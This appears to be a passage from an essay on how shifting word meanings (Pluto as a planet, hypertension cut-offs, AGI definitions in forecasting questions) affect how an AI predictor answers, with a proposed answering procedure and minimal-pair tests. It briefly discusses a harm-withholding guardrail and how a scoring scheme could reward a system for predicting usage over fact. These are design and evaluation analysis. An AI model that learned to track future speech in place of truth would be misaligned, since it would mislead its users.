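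This is a fair reply to Brown's example, but it makes the view harder to apply, since a single change can have both kinds of cause. It also leaves another worry, which Jackman's *Construction and continuity* (2020) attributes to Sarah Sawyer. If a community's later use helps fix the meaning, it is hard to see how the whole community could later get the meaning wrong.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that speakers would need a standing belief about their word that allows for events they cannot foresee. This objection seems less serious, because Jussi Haukioja's *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) requires only that speakers be disposed to reconsider their use of a word if they learned how people would use it later. Similarly, someone can be disposed to accept a referee's decision without any belief about what it will be.

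Even a temporal externalist has little reason to think that a vote in 2033 could make Pluto a planet today. The 2006 resolution lists the eight planets by name, so the IAU's present sense of "planet" already excludes Pluto. Isaacman's stated reason for reclassifying Pluto, to give Tombaugh credit, is also pragmatic. Temporal externalism is more plausible for bodies that the present definitions don't clearly cover, such as a Jupiter-sized object orbiting a brown dwarf that orbits a star.

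### How forecasters pin a question down

People who run forecasting contests have to decide who was right even if philosophers still disagree about what a term means. They therefore write *resolution criteria*, which specify what will count as "yes", by what date, and on whose authority. For Pluto, "yes" might mean that an IAU resolution in force on 1 January 2035 classes it as a planet. A forecaster can then give a probability of 8% without any view on what a planet really is.

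The wording of criteria can be disputed too. In 2025 traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. But Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who decided that the answer was no. During the dispute, traders were therefore forecasting how the voters would use the word "suit".

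A market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election had a different fault. Its rules gave official information as the main source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting, and they did not make clear enough which should prevail if the two conflicted. The electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but much of the press doubted the result, and the people voting on how to resolve the market decided in favour of his opponent, Edmundo González.

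Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the criteria used, even when nobody disputes them. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI's arrival, each with different criteria. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for one and October 2032 for the other.

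| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio |
| Other requirements | Do well on a reading test and school mathematics, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Do well on academic questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car |

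Much of the four-year gap probably comes from the model car, which requires a robot. The same person could give both dates, so the gap is not a disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Someone who quotes either date as "when forecasters expect AGI" has chosen a definition without saying so.

Fixed criteria keep a forecast's meaning stable, but what people mean by "AGI" can still change. The first question refers to the Loebner Prize, a discontinued chatbot contest. A system might have every ability on the list for years before anyone ran the tests, or people might stop regarding the list as a good description of AGI. A forecast that still answered Metaculus's question well would then be a poor answer to what most users mean when they ask when AGI will arrive.

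### Forecasting speech instead of fact

An AI like Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the IAU will vote to call Pluto a planet, as it would for any other event. But the vote would decide how to use a word, so the estimate is a forecast of what people will say. The design stores what people say as communication acts to keep it separate from what is true. If the system gave 0.08 as the probability that Pluto will be a planet, without adding that the number was about a vote, it would mix the two. A successful publicity campaign could raise the figure to 0.2 without any change in Pluto or in what anyone knew about it.

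Training could encourage the mistake. Suppose developers put the question to two systems now and score the answers in 2035 by whether textbooks then list Pluto as a planet. One system answers 0.001, because it takes "planet" in the present sense, and the other answers 0.08. A common penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. If the chance of a change is 8%, the expected penalty is about 0.55 for the first system and 0.28 for the second. The developers would be rewarding the second system for predicting usage, and it might do the same on questions about facts, where future textbooks can be wrong.

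Developers can avoid this by splitting the question into two statements and scoring each by its own evidence:

- On 1 January 2035, Pluto meets the IAU's 2006 definition of a planet.
- On 1 January 2035, the IAU's definition of a planet includes Pluto.

Astronomical measurements bear on the first, and the IAU's records on the second. A doctor or an insurer could do the same with hypertension.

The second statement has a further difficulty if many people consult the system, because its forecast may influence the vote. Suppose the chance of readmission is 0.08 plus half of whatever probability the system announces, because some astronomers take the forecast as a sign of where opinion is heading. If the system announced 0.08, the true chance would be 0.12. The only accurate announcement is 0.16, since 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16. That announcement would double the chance that Pluto becomes a planet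 again, without any new evidence about Pluto.

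## Rules for choosing the meaning an answer should follow

A user who types "Is Pluto a planet?" without naming a definition still needs an answer, so the system has to choose a meaning. It could follow one of five rules:

- *Original sense*: use the meaning the words had in the source text.
- *Asker's sense*: use the meaning the person asking has in mind.
- *Expert sense*: use the meaning specialists give the words now.
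- *Reformed sense*: use the best meaning anyone has proposed.
- *Separate answers*: answer once for each meaning in use.

The comparison of these rules is an argument, not a published finding, except where it names a source.

### Four questions under five rules

The original-sense rule needs a source text for each question. Suppose the texts are a 1990 astronomy textbook, a 2010 health report, Priestley's account of his experiments and the Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. For hypertension, the 2011 to 2014 survey is close enough in date to the 2010 report to show how the rules differ.

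| Rule | Is Pluto a planet? | What share of US adults had hypertension in 2010? | Did Priestley breathe oxygen? | Will AGI exist by 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sense | Yes | 32% | No answer, because the word did not exist yet | Probably |
| Asker's sense | Usually no | 32% or 46%, depending on the asker's purpose | Yes | Depends on what the asker means by AGI |
| Expert sense | No for the IAU, yes for some planetary scientists | 46% for American cardiologists, 32% for European ones | Yes | No agreed definition |
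| Reformed sense | Yes by roundness, no by the 2024 mass limits | Depends on where treatment starts to do more good than harm | Yes | Depends on whose proposal is best |
| Separate answers | No (IAU 2006), yes (1990 textbooks), yes (round bodies) | 32% (140/90), 46% (130/80) | Yes | Probably, on both Metaculus questions |

"Probably" means a chance above 50%, which follows from median forecasts of 2028 and 2032.

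The expert and reformed rules often fail to pick one answer because experts disagree among themselves, and so do reformers. In the Priestley case, four of the five rules give the same answer, so a system would waste the user's time by asking which sense of "oxygen" they meant.

### How the rules do on four tests

A good rule should lead the system to answer the question the user asked. The answer should not change when developers retrain the system, unless they have added relevant evidence, and nobody should be able to change it just by changing a definition. The user must also be able to use the answer.

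| Rule | Answers what the user asked? | Stable under retraining? | Safe from redefinition? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sense | Only if the question is about the text | Mostly | Yes | Only with an explanation of the old sense |
| Asker's sense | Yes, if the system identifies it | Only if the system keeps identifying it correctly | Until the asker adopts the new definition | Yes |
| Expert sense | Often, for technical terms | No | No | If the user knows which experts it follows |
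| Reformed sense | Rarely | No | No | Only by people who accept the reform |
| Separate answers | Yes, if the list includes the asker's sense | Yes, apart from additions to the list | Yes, for senses already listed | Not if the list is long |

The reformed sense does worst on the first test. Belleri argues that an answer in a new sense is strictly irrelevant when the inquiry doesn't allow changes of meaning, as when a child asks an adult whether fish lay eggs.

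The expert sense has a less obvious fault, which is that a change in definition can look to users like a correction. A system trained before November 2017 would put the rate of hypertension at about 32%, and a retrained version would put it at about 46% for the same adults. A committee can therefore move the answer by 14 points by changing the definition, without any new blood pressure measurements, and a company that sells blood pressure drugs might benefit from the higher figure.

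The asker's sense is the natural first choice, but a system often has to guess it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes asking a language model in Russian how long crows lay eggs for, a clumsy way of asking about incubation. Given only the question, the model answered with the number of eggs. When the researchers put an example about the year of Pushkin's birth before the question, it gave the breeding season, and with two examples it gave the incubation time. This is a single case, and the researchers changed the prompt rather than retraining the model. But if an unrelated example can change how a model interprets a question, retraining plausibly could too.

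The system could ask what the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Its instructions for spotting ambiguity cover questions that could refer to different time periods, so the finding applies to some cases of changed meaning. Asking also takes the user's time, and someone who has never heard that there are two cut-offs for hypertension may not know which one they mean.

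### Why an average over senses misleads

A system that cannot tell which sense a user means might average its answers. In the invented population used earlier to compare cut-offs for systolic pressure, about 20% of people are above 140 and about 39% are above 130. With equal weights, the average is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 39% = 29.5%.

That prevalence is wrong under both definitions. It would be right for a cut-off of about 135, which neither guideline uses for clinic readings.

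If a system gives equal weight to the 1990 and 2006 senses of "planet", its averaged probability that Pluto is a planet is 0.5, although it is nearly certain of the answer in each sense. Bengio and colleagues describe a *confidence classifier*, which turns a probability near 1 into "true", one near 0 into "false" and anything else into "unknown". Given 0.5, it would return "unknown", even though astronomers know everything that matters to the question.

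The missing information can be measured. The *entropy* of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*),

which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, discuss a method that subtracts the average entropy within each interpretation from the entropy of the averaged answer. What remains is the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

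| Case | Probability in each sense | Average | Total entropy | Due to ambiguity | Due to missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A new body of uncertain mass | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both cases produce the same average but call for different responses. Nahum and colleagues recommend clarification or no answer when the problem is ambiguity, and hedging, looking something up or improving the model when the problem is missing knowledge.

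Bengio and colleagues want ambiguous questions to make a model uncertain, but this may not happen without special training. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, found that sampling a model's answer repeatedly did not recover the different readings of an ambiguous question. Most of their experiments used a small model, so this may be less true of larger ones.

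Averaging across readings does make sense when a system has to make a single decision. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Suppose a word in the description of the harm has two readings, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the system releases the answer, the chance of harm is 0.4 on the first reading and 0.001 on the second. If it withholds the answer, the chance is 0.001 on both. The average chance after release is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.041, so release multiplies the odds of harm by about 43. The unlikely reading rightly makes the guardrail cautious. Unlike the guardrail, which can only release or withhold, an answer to a reader can give each reading its own line.

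### A procedure for answering

The procedure proposed here combines separate answers with a check on whether the differences matter:

1. List the senses in use, with a source for each.
2. Answer the question under each sense, using evidence that fits that sense.
3. If the highest and lowest answers differ by no more than a stated tolerance, give one answer.
4. Otherwise, give the answers separately and name the sense of each, starting with the one the user most likely means.

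Take the question about hypertension in 2010, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The two senses in use are a pressure of at least 140/90 and one of at least 130/80. The answers are 31.9% and 45.6%, which differ by 13.7 points, so the system reports both:

- About 32% of US adults had hypertension by the 140/90 cut-off that American doctors used in 2010.
- About 46% had it by the 130/80 cut-off that they have used since 2017.

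It should add that the figures come from a survey of 2011 to 2014.

Now suppose the user asks what share of adults should have been taking medication for high blood pressure. The older guideline recommended it for 34.3% of the same adults and the newer one for 36.2%. These differ by only 1.9 points, so the AI can give one answer, between 34% and 36%. A range is better than an average here because it includes both figures.

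The tolerance has to suit the use. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.04 are less than 4 percentage points apart, but someone worried about a rare disaster would want to know that one is 40 times the other, so the system should compare ratios when probabilities are small. One answer can cover both Metaculus questions for a user who only wants to know whether AGI is more likely than not by 2035, but a user who wants an exact probability probably needs two answers.

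The first step is open to abuse if anyone can add a sense to the list by proposing one. The system should include a sense only if there is evidence that people use it, or if the user asks for it. Posting a new definition online would not be enough evidence, but a planetary scientist's sense of "planet" qualifies because it appears in published research.

Matching answers can be misleading too. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model may give the same answer under different interpretations because it has information about only one of them. A system that had learned only the newer hypertension figures might answer 46% for both cut-offs and wrongly treat the choice between them as unimportant. It should therefore merge answers only if it has evidence for each. In another of their examples, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to its tip or to its highest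 occupied floor, but a follow-up question could depend on which was meant, so the system should keep its list of senses for the rest of the conversation even after a correct merger.

There is some evidence that models can produce answers in this form. Saparina and Lapata trained a small language model to list up to five interpretations of a question, each with its own answer. One of their questions follows a passage about Silesia and asks what other state ruled it, which could mean the state before Bohemia or a later one. On ambiguous conversational questions like this one, the model found every valid answer 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for a much larger model that had only been given instructions.

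However, the model often added interpretations that nobody intended to unambiguous questions, so only 41% of the answers it listed for those questions were correct. The third step of the procedure removes an unnecessary interpretation if it gives the same answer as the others, but not if it leads to a wrong answer. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better than a list when there are more than five interpretations.

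The wording of an answer also matters. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) asks models to pair each answer with the conditions for the interpretation it follows. Belleri similarly advises people who revise a term to mention the revision when they answer. Belleri thinks mentioning changes in meaning is good practice even when nobody made them deliberately, because meanings change anyway.

### Testing a system with minimal pairs

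A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in one respect, so any difference between the outputs has a known cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such pairs to check whether a predictor understands its statements. One pair would consist of a question about whether a claim is true and a question about whether somebody made it. Others would consist of paraphrases, translations, contradictions or entailments.

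The pairs in the next table extend their suggestion to changes of meaning. The patient in the third row takes no medication and has a usual blood pressure of 134/84.

| What changes | Example | What a good system does | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date described | "In 1990 [or 2010], Pluto met the IAU's 2006 definition of a planet" | Gives a probability near 0 for both | A higher probability for 1990, as if Pluto had changed |
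| The date of the source | A textbook from 1990 [or 2010] states that Pluto is a planet. Is this true in the author's sense? | Gives a much higher probability for 1990 | The same probability for both |
| Whether the question states a definition | "This patient has hypertension", alone and with each cut-off | Gives near 0 for 140/90 and near 1 for 130/80, and names the sense when the question does not | A probability in between when the question gives no cut-off |
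| Whether training included a redefinition | The same question to versions trained before and after the 2017 guideline | Gives the same answer if the question states the cut-off | A different answer despite the stated cut-off |

The first two rows involve different dates: the time a sentence describes and the time it was written. A system could handle the time described correctly and still ignore the time of writing.

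For the last row, developers have to allow for new facts, because later texts contain more than a new guideline. They can do this by asking each version the question with and without a definition. If *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities from the earlier and later versions, *s* is the plain sentence and *s*<sub>*d*</sub> is the same sentence with its old definition stated, then

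change due to meaning ≈ [*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) − *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)] − [*Q*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>*d*</sub>) − *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>*d*</sub>)].

Suppose the probability that the patient has hypertension rises from 0.05 to 0.75 when the question gives no cut-off, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 when it specifies 140/90. The change in meaning accounts for about 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 of the first rise, and the remaining 0.02 comes from new evidence or noise in training.

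For a cleaner test, developers could train two copies of a system on the same texts, but include in one copy's training a fictional resolution that redefines a term. The resolution changes no facts, so both copies should give the same answers to questions that state a definition. Developers could also put an unfamiliar definition into a question, such as "For this question, a planet is any body in the Solar System that is heavier than the Moon and lighter than the Sun". Jupiter's moon Ganymede then counts as a planet and Pluto does not, so a system that repeats a familiar list of planets would get Ganymede wrong.

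Developers would not have to wait for a finished Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments starting from an existing language model could provide evidence about the approach, even though Scientist AI's Predictor is not supposed to start from one.

The tests need controls too. The question about crows shows that irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer, so developers should measure how much their results vary when they add an unrelated example. They should also include questions whose words have kept their meaning, such as "How many moons does Mars have?", to catch systems that invent meanings for words.

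*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) includes a question about the reply "Drop the lore man", which could be a request to tell a story or to leave it out, and a model gets full credit only if it explains both readings. A test of changed meanings could similarly require a model to explain every sense in use, and deduct marks for any sense that nobody uses.
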